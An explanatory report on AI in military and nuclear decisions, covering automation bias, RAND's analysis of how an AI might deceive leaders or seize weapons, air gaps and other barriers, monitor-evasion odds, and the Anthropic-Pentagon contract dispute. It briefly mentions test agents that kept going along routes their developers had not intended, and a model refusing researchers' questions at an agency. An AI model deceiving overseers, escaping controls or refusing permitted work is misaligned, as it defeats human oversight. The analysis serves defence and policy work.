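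Judging the software's advice may also be harder in a real command post than in the experiment. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while the officer with a ranked list of vehicles sees the software's answer first. About half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, and earlier research found that people make more of these errors with software that is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen a system be right for months has less reason to keep checking it. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, such as the officer failing to look for the four launchers that the software missed.

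The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could therefore mislead even careful officers.

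### Better advice, and ways to check it

Rejecting correct information from a computer can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

Language models can sometimes be a calming influence too. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and it first chose to return its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, facing a different opponent in the same scenario, had launched a full-scale attack by the fourth turn. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could do most for stability as a tool for exploring how crises might unfold,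 helping leaders see where escalation gets out of control and where they can contain it. Models are much more useful for this in peacetime, when analysts can run many versions and question the results, than during an attack, when a leader may see only one answer.

An independent source of information is probably the most reliable safeguard against a model's mistakes, as it is against a false report. If the officer also had radar that confirmed 90% of the launchers on the list of 75 and wrongly confirmed 5% of the other vehicles, about 32 launchers and two other vehicles would remain. The share of real targets would rise from less than half to about 94%, but the officer would miss about four more launchers.

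Displaying the model's uncertainty would help if the numbers are accurate, meaning that about nine in ten vehicles marked 90% turn out to be launchers. Engineers can check this on a test range, but the numbers may be wrong on the first day of a war if the enemy paints or covers its launchers differently. The display could also show how many launchers the model usually misses.

Faster analysis can give officers more time to think, but only if commanders use the time saved for that. Kahn and colleagues credit decision-support software with helping the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period, so at least some of the time saved was used to strike more targets. A rule requiring five minutes for each of the 20 vehicles would lengthen the work from half an hour to 100 minutes. Such a delay is reasonable for a parked launcher that officers can keep watching, but hardly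 possible for an incoming missile.

Officers also need practice in disagreeing with software. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make people check recommendations themselves, while oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Officers could be required to record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, as the participants in the experiments did. Commanders would also have to avoid procedures that require staff to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies, since an officer who follows them may have no personal bias.

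Exercises could include planted errors, so that officers get used to finding them. But if the software were always wrong, officers would learn to ignore it and might repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew. In some cases, therefore, the software should be right and the officer's first impression wrong.

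## The case for physical barriers and the replies, 2025 to 2026

Better displays and slower procedures help an officer judge a model's advice, but they cannot stop a model that can send commands itself. A physical barrier removes the route those commands would take. Much of the recent case for such barriers comes from researchers at RAND, who began in 2025 with a study of what an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

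### What an AI would need to cause extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They estimated how much harm nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate could do, and what an AI would have to control to cause each.

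The RAND report found that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the report found that AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain, an AI might deceive the people with authority over nuclear weapons, or an AI might gain control of the weapons without permission, most likely through computer networks. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data.

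The researchers found disease harder to judge. They could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, and they did not rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

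Heating the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat but were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. Anyone attempting it would also have to hide chemical production on that scale from international monitors.

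In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, be able to keep running without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough. RAND concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The reasoning resembles Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Physical barriers are meant to prevent the AI from controlling key systems.

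A single nuclear strike requires much less. The AI would need either control of a weapon, which a barrier can prevent, or an officer who believed a false warning. It would not need to outlast its maintainers or to want extinction, since a misread radar image might be enough.

### Extinction or loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected that RAND had set the wrong test, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

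This is a good objection to treating extinction as the threshold for concern. It also weakens one of RAND's four requirements, because coerced people could keep the power stations running. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and had soldiers to occupy the country. An AI would need an equivalent to those soldiers, such as robots or human allies, so it would still have to control physical systems or persuade people.

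The Observatory also pointed out that a superintelligence might use a method other than the three RAND studied, an objection that further study of those three could not answer. But the objection does not help a defence ministry decide where to put barriers, and existing weapons are worth protecting in any case.

Its most useful observation for nuclear policy is that the RAND report treated deception and unauthorised control as serious routes to nuclear use, but discounted them as extinction risks because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. For anyone guarding nuclear weapons, those routes matter far more than whether humanity would survive.

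The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and AI safety research. The Observatory considers this a "wait and see" approach and calls it irresponsible. But fewer warheads would reduce the danger from human leaders as well as from AI.

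### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

In a later RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose that safeguards could work even against a superintelligence if they rest on limits that apply to any intelligence. Some calculations take too many steps for any computer, a channel can carry only so much information, and nothing can move an object without some physical means of acting on it. They present this as a hypothesis and do not expect a perfect defence. They aim to make attacks harder, gain time and increase the chance that somebody notices.

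They borrow their method from security engineering, which separates a building block, or "primitive", that rests on mathematics or physics from the way people use it. An unbreakable code is a primitive. A protocol sets out how the sender and receiver use the code, and practices, such as destroying old keys, keep the protocol workable. A threat model states what the attacker can do. This method is useful for arguing about superintelligence, because nobody can clearly answer whether it could get out until somebody specifies its abilities.

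In their main example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. At first AIvan can find stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. As its abilities grow, the defenders move their keys offline, add shielding against radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message. Suppose Alice wants to send the code 5831, and she and Bob already share the key 2964. She subtracts each digit of the key from the matching digit of the code, adding ten when the result is negative, and sends 3977. Bob adds the key back digit by digit, ignoring any tens, and recovers 5831. AIvan sees only 3977. Each of the 10,000 possible codes would produce that number under exactly one key, so AIvan can learn nothing from it about which code Alice sent, however intelligent he is.

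That guarantee assumes that the key is truly random, that AIvan has never seen it and that Alice never uses it again. The LessWrong post *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* acknowledges that one-time pads failed unexpectedly during the Second World War despite the proof. In the best-known case, Soviet code-makers issued some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read messages. The pad also guarantees only secrecy, so Bob needs a separate check that the message came from Alice and that nobody changed it.

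The same arithmetic can split the launch code 5831 between two officers, with one holding 2964 and the other 3977. Neither number alone reveals anything about the code, but the officers can reconstruct it by combining them, and the split no longer protects it once they do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest shared secrets of this kind, along with rules requiring several people's authorisation, to make persuasion harder.

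Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on the amount of computation an attacker would need. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tested 10^30 of them every second would need more than 10^39 years on average to find the right one. A more intelligent attacker could not shorten that search much, but might find a mathematical shortcut that avoids it. Nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible, either for today's standard methods or for those designed to resist quantum computers.

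| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No command or data crosses over a network | Nobody has added a connection, and whatever people carry across is harmless |
| One-way link | Nothing travels back along that link | The link faces the right way, and no other connection runs alongside it |
| Shielding | Radio signals cross much more weakly, by a factor of ten in field strength for every 20 decibels | Staff keep the doors shut and maintain the seals |
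| Encryption that resists quantum computers | Reading the message without the key would take too long | The mathematics has no shortcut, and the key stays secret |
| One-time pad | An intercepted message reveals nothing except its length | The key is random and secret, and nobody uses it twice |
| Split secret | Anyone with too few shares learns nothing | The holders do not pool their shares for the wrong reason |
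| Authorisation by several people | One person's consent is not enough | The people judge independently |
| Low-capacity link | Only a limited amount of data can cross in a given time | The dangerous message is a long one |

How well a low-capacity link protects depends on the threat. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of a building would take about 250 years. But a short message can still do damage, as with the low-bandwidth oracle, and the Observatory objects that an AI may need very little bandwidth.

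Writers on superintelligence agree that physical limits exist but disagree about how much protection they give. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that tiny uncertainties grow until some motion becomes impossible for any intelligence to predict. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physical law permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that superiority in only one or two respects may be decisive. Both arguments can be right, because a machine that can't predict next month's weather may still find a flaw in a badly maintained network. Most real networks are far less secure than physics would allow.

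### Too many systems and too little time

The Observatory, which thinks the hypothesis deserves more work, explains its main attraction well. Developers can contain an AI where it runs, or other people can protect the things it might attack. Containment does nothing about a stolen model or an open-weight model run without safeguards, but a barrier around a missile works against any AI, whether the danger comes from a faulty goal, a hostile state or an unscrupulous company.

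RAND's paper suggests that many current safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. The Observatory doubts that existing barriers are good enough. It replies that people of ordinary intelligence have already defeated several of them, and cites Stuxnet, which got past an air gap. That was a failure of practice, not physics, because data crossed a gap that somebody had assumed it would not cross. The reply is still persuasive, since defenders have to rely on practice as well as physics.

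The number of things to protect is a bigger problem. The Observatory lists weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars, and an attacker needs a gap in only one of them. Suppose each system has three barriers, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing, and an attack succeeds only if all three fail. One system then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being open to attack. Among 5,000 such systems, the chance that at least one is open is about 46%, while among 50 it is about 0.6%. Hardening the whole economy against a superintelligence therefore looks unrealistic, but a short list of weapons and command centres is much more manageable.

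Time is also short. The Observatory notes that RAND's approach may take years because it requires engineers to evaluate security repeatedly. If AI abilities improved very quickly, the barriers would always be out of date. Governments would also have to pay for protection against a danger that many officials do not yet take seriously. Barriers that depend least on the attacker's ability are better suited to rapid AI progress. If no cable connects two systems, a new model cannot cross the gap any more easily than an old one, though it may be better at deceiving the people on either side.

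None of this would stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon. Barriers around existing arsenals protect only those arsenals.

### Options and motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what an AI is able to do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants to do. Option control can change the AI's abilities or its environment, and a physical barrier changes the environment. The distinction is close to Bostrom's, but Carlsmith explains more precisely how one kind of control can make up for the lack of the other.

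An AI's motives matter for preventing a takeover only if it has an option with a real chance of letting it take over. Its motives must then lead it to refuse that option every time. Developers cannot safely give the AI a real opportunity to take over as practice, so they have to hope that good behaviour in training carries over. If they use option control to deny the AI such options, they may never need to offer that opportunity.

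Monitoring can also remove an AI's options if it catches harmful actions before they take effect. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five unnoticed actions to escape and a monitor checks one action in a thousand, so the AI has a 99.5% chance of avoiding every check (0.999^5). Checking every action does not help if the response comes too late. A missing connection avoids both problems because it blocks every command immediately, without anyone having to recognise the command as harmful.

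Carlsmith is nevertheless pessimistic about using option control alone against a full superintelligence. Such a system might find plans that people could not devise, or could not recognise in time. Blocking those plans might require other superintelligent systems, which could cooperate with the one they were guarding. Still, he thinks that writers on AI have paid too little attention to option control, especially for systems around human level.

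His pessimism applies most strongly to the broad aim of blocking every route to power. Keeping a model from commanding one launcher is a much narrower aim, because the designer needs to know only the routes into that launcher, not everything a superintelligence might attempt. A model's motives still matter wherever it must have some options to be useful. In the 2026 test incidents, agents found routes their developers had not intended. Some models stopped once they recognised that a target was real, while others carried on.

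Carlsmith also considers making cooperation more attractive, for example by promising an AI resources in return for good behaviour. These promises could support a barrier but not replace one, because they have the same weakness as Bostrom's incentives and the AI would also have to value the reward more than a takeover that was likely to succeed.

### A one-way link for missile warnings

Suppose a radar station sends its readings to a command centre through a one-way link. The link is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the radar end and only a receiver at the command centre. An AI model at the command centre summarises the readings for the officers.

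That model can't use this fibre to change the radar's settings, delete its records or spread to its computers, because the command centre has nothing that can send light the other way. This guarantee is as good as any in security engineering, and it does not depend on how intelligent the model is.

Suppose that software at the radar station reports 200 missiles that do not exist. The fibre carries the report to the officers as designed. This is RAND's "hard" deception, and the link offers no protection against it, because it controls the direction of the data but not whether the data is true. The link also makes checking slightly harder, since the officers cannot use it to ask the radar station for a second check and have to telephone instead.

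A second, independent sensor helps far more. Suppose a radar and a satellite system each show a false mass attack for ten minutes, once a year on average, at unrelated times. The two false alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years (20 minutes of possible overlap out of 525,600 minutes in a year). But if one false alarm in a hundred came from something that feeds both systems, such as shared software or test data, officers would see a false attack on both systems about once a century, and nearly all of these joint false alarms would come from the shared fault. An attacker who could tamper with both systems could cause both false alarms at the same time.

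Requiring both sensors to agree also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor detects a real attack 95% of the time, both detect it only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). An enemy could also block the warning by disabling one sensor. It is therefore better to treat disagreement as a reason to investigate than as proof that nothing is happening.

Manual authentication means that a person checks where a message came from using something the network does not carry, such as a sealed code or a telephone call to someone they know. This exposes an impostor posing as the radar station, but not a genuine message that is wrong. The false warnings of June 1980 came from NORAD's equipment, so they would have passed a check on the sender alone. A call to someone who can look at the radar's raw returns is more useful, though it takes up some of the few minutes available.

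A two-person rule prevents one officer from acting alone, but it adds little protection when both officers read the same false report, as the earlier calculation of joint consent showed.

| What goes wrong | One-way link | Independent sensor | Manual authentication | Two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model at the command centre tries to alter the radar | Prevents it over that link | No effect | No effect | No effect |
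| Radar software reports missiles that do not exist | No effect | Exposes it, unless the sensors share the fault | Exposes it only if someone checks the raw data | Little effect |
| An impostor poses as the radar station | No effect | May expose it | Exposes it | Little effect |
| One officer tries to launch alone | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the officer lacks a valid code | Prevents it |

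The launch procedure is a further barrier, because officers who believe the false warning still cannot produce a valid presidential order. But the president may receive the same warning, and a genuine order based on false information would pass every code check.

### People and equipment that cross the gap

An isolated system still needs engineers to repair it and update its software, so people and equipment must still cross the gap. Its parts and programs also come from suppliers, and any fault present before the system was isolated will remain afterwards. Insiders such as operators and administrators can misuse their legitimate access, or someone else can exploit it through them.

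All of these weaknesses existed before AI, and armed forces already screen staff, test new equipment and require more than one person to be present for sensitive work. AI could increase the danger by making it easier to contact and deceive the people involved. It could also help a defender search new software for faults, but the operator would then have to trust the model that searched it.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around a security measure that leave it intact. They argue that an AI can't count on persuading anyone and risks exposing itself whenever it tries. The Observatory considers this the stronger part of their work, but doubts that layers of people can reliably make the AI's chance of success vanishingly small. That depends largely on whether the layers are separate. If one contractor maintains the radar, the satellite receiver and the command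 centre's displays, deceiving that contractor may defeat several barriers at once.

### After an AI has spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three ways to fight an AI that had already spread around the world and found none of them reliable. He chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with global effect. A government that neglected its barriers could therefore not rely on these measures to stop a dangerous AI in an emergency.

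The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may also be well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate.

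Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread, but the network has few central points of failure. American organisations run nine of the twelve groups of root servers in the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. But an AI could work without the names, and other computers keep copies of the records for a while. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and many private lines. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but the AI would still be running on the computers it had already reached.

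The remaining option is to release other AI programs that compete with the dangerous one for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising, partly because the defenders could give their programs entire data centres to run on. But no such programs exist, and the limits that kept them under human control might also make them too weak to defeat the dangerous one.

In reaching these conclusions, Vermeer deliberately left out local emergency measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These may work well if people act before the AI has spread, but even they need preparation. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for analysing such incidents and responding to them.

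Vermeer concludes that prevention is essential and that countries should plan together before a crisis. For weapons, that is a strong argument for building the barriers early, since none of his three emergency options would reliably take a launcher back from an AI that already controlled it. Early separation would also make an emergency internet shutdown less damaging. He lists military functions among those that depend on the internet. A government whose nuclear command network relied on it would risk cutting off its own forces to stop the AI. If the network already worked without the internet, officers could still receive warnings and cancel orders during the shutdown.

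## Limits on weapons use in contracts, policies and law, 2025 to 2026

A company that supplies an AI model can refuse to sell it, train it to refuse certain tasks, or write limits into the contract, but it cannot physically isolate its customer's weapons from the model. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed how much protection a contract gives.

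### The 2025 contracts

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon began using special versions, called Claude Gov, in March 2025, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

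The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press.

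In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

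### The Maduro raid and the missile question

Two conversations made the negotiations worse, and the sides disagree about both. One followed American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a software company that works with Anthropic. An administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's use in a way that implied disapproval, because the raid involved shooting. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with partners beyond routine technical matters.

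Claude's exact role in the raid is unclear, but nobody has claimed that it operated a weapon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted the use. In the California case, the government did not dispute that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports that, in the other conversation, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

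Michael later told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If they did say this, he was right to object, because officers with half an hour's warning of an attack cannot spend part of that time phoning a supplier. But listing missile defence as a permitted use in the contract could have solved the problem.

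### The refusal and the blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

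Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

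### Reliability and the right to decide

Amodei's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He said Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The 2026 war games and test incidents support his caution only indirectly, because none of them put a model in charge of a real weapon.

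Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Unlike the president, who appoints the defence secretary, a chief executive cannot be voted out by the public. Officials also complained that the limits had large grey areas and that they could not negotiate every use separately. These arguments are stronger when a supplier is hard to replace, because a sole supplier's contract terms can become national policy by default. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that other companies' models were behind Claude in specialised government work.

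The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract. An elected government has the right to decide whether autonomous weapons are worth their risks, but its decision cannot make a particular model reliable. Similarly, an engine maker that refuses to certify a lorry engine for helicopters is judging the engine and leaves aviation policy to others.

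That comparison covers only part of Anthropic's case. The company also said that removing the limits would contradict its values, and it objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law had not kept up with the technology. The Pentagon's claim that public officials should decide is much stronger on questions like these. If models become reliable enough to operate weapons, it will become clearer how much of Anthropic's objection was technical.

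The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If that was true, the limits would have blocked little that the department wanted to do at the time, and the argument was mostly about future uses and who would control them.

### Opposite rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. On 27 August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, had given the company no fair chance to respond first, and had no sound basis for calling it a saboteur.

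Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the court found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

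The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law to cover "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do something, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges said the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the narrower law.

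Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had discounted what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the military version. The worry about future versions is more reasonable, since a newly trained model may refuse a task that its predecessor performed. Testing before deployment should catch many such changes, though.

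Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If her warning is right, suppliers will find it harder to insist on any limits.

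On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

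Neither ruling settles whether a language model is fit to operate a weapon. The dispute also shows a weakness of relying on supplier contracts to keep AI away from weapons, because the limits end when the customer changes supplier. Once the Pentagon replaces Claude, its uses of AI depend on what the next company has agreed to.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In July 2026 it published principles for national security work, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for "high-stakes automated decisions". It also supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses, and says companies should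 help inform decisions about AI in national security, "not make them alone".

In outline, OpenAI's terms prohibit everything that Anthropic's did and add a third category. It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them after blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on two similar limits. One possible explanation is that the contracts define the prohibited uses differently. In an internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. The California court's findings suggest another explanation, that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic more for its public criticism than for its contract terms.

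Much depends on the meaning of "direct". A model that steers a drone to a target it has chosen is clearly directing an autonomous weapon. But a model at headquarters might instead compile a list of 50 vehicles, which drones made by another company then hunt without further approval. OpenAI could say that the drones' own software directs them, although the people in the vehicles would be in the same danger. The prohibition on high-stakes automated decisions might cover this case, but only if compiling the list counts as a decision.

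### Keeping the model in the cloud

A supplier might also try to keep its model out of weapons by running it only in the cloud, meaning in data centres that users reach over a network. It could argue that an autonomous weapon needs its software on board, so the model cannot power a drone if the supplier never releases a copy to install on one.

Cloud-only deployment prevents a model from running aboard the weapon. A drone that relied on the model would lose access to it whenever an enemy jammed the connection, which makes the model much less useful for fighting far from base. Cloud-only deployment may also let the supplier run classifiers or withdraw access, if the customer's security rules allow it. Anthropic could do neither with the models it had delivered to the Pentagon.

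But the model's output can still guide a weapon. Suppose a drone photographs a road and takes two seconds to send the image to a data centre. The model there picks out a lorry in three seconds, and the lorry's coordinates reach the drone one second later. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 100 metres in those six seconds, so the drone needs simple tracking software of its own to hit it. The model has still chosen the target, from a building that may be thousands of kilometres away. If nobody has to approve the choice, the model has direct access to the weapon.

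The link also does not have to be live. The model could produce a list of coordinates in the evening for staff to load into missiles the next morning. Having people handle the list adds little protection if they load it without examining the targets. The location of the model therefore matters less than whether a person has to make a real decision between its output and the weapon. A contract could require such a decision, for instance by having a named officer select each target.

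### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" would permit autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them. The main restrictions are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

Designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The armed forces must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review them. Senior officials must also approve most of them before development and again before use in the field.

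A weapon that passes these steps may select and attack targets, including people, without anyone approving each attack. The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank within ten square kilometres of desert might satisfy it by exercising judgment over the choice of weapon, place and time. The same order over a town would be much harder to defend, but the directive does not set a number of civilians or a size of area at which such an order becomes unacceptable.

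The directive also does little about decision support, because a person who approves a target that software proposed counts as having selected it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, which is also when commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon. Because the directive is department policy, an administration can rewrite it without asking Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

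### The Senate's proposals for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put some of these rules into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. If they became law, a defence secretary could no longer remove them alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add that operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses.

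Record-keeping could be the most useful of these requirements. After a mistaken strike, investigators could check whether the model had misidentified a bus or an officer had ignored its warning. They would still need someone to test the systems, but the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

The draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore decide alone to launch, using a target list drawn up by an AI model.

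The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the bill would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. This support for military AI probably helps explain why the Republican majority accepted language that mostly came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

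| Rule | May a model rank targets for an officer? | May it operate a weapon that selects its own targets? | May it decide to launch a nuclear weapon? | Who can change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military terms | Apparently yes | No, though Anthropic says it accepted missile defence | No, on a natural reading | Anthropic and the customer |
| OpenAI's principles | Yes, unless this counts as a high-stakes automated decision | No | No | OpenAI and the customer |
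| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, usually after senior review | A separate policy requires a person | The Pentagon |
| Senate draft | Yes | Yes, if operators can supervise and stop it | No | Congress, if the draft becomes law |

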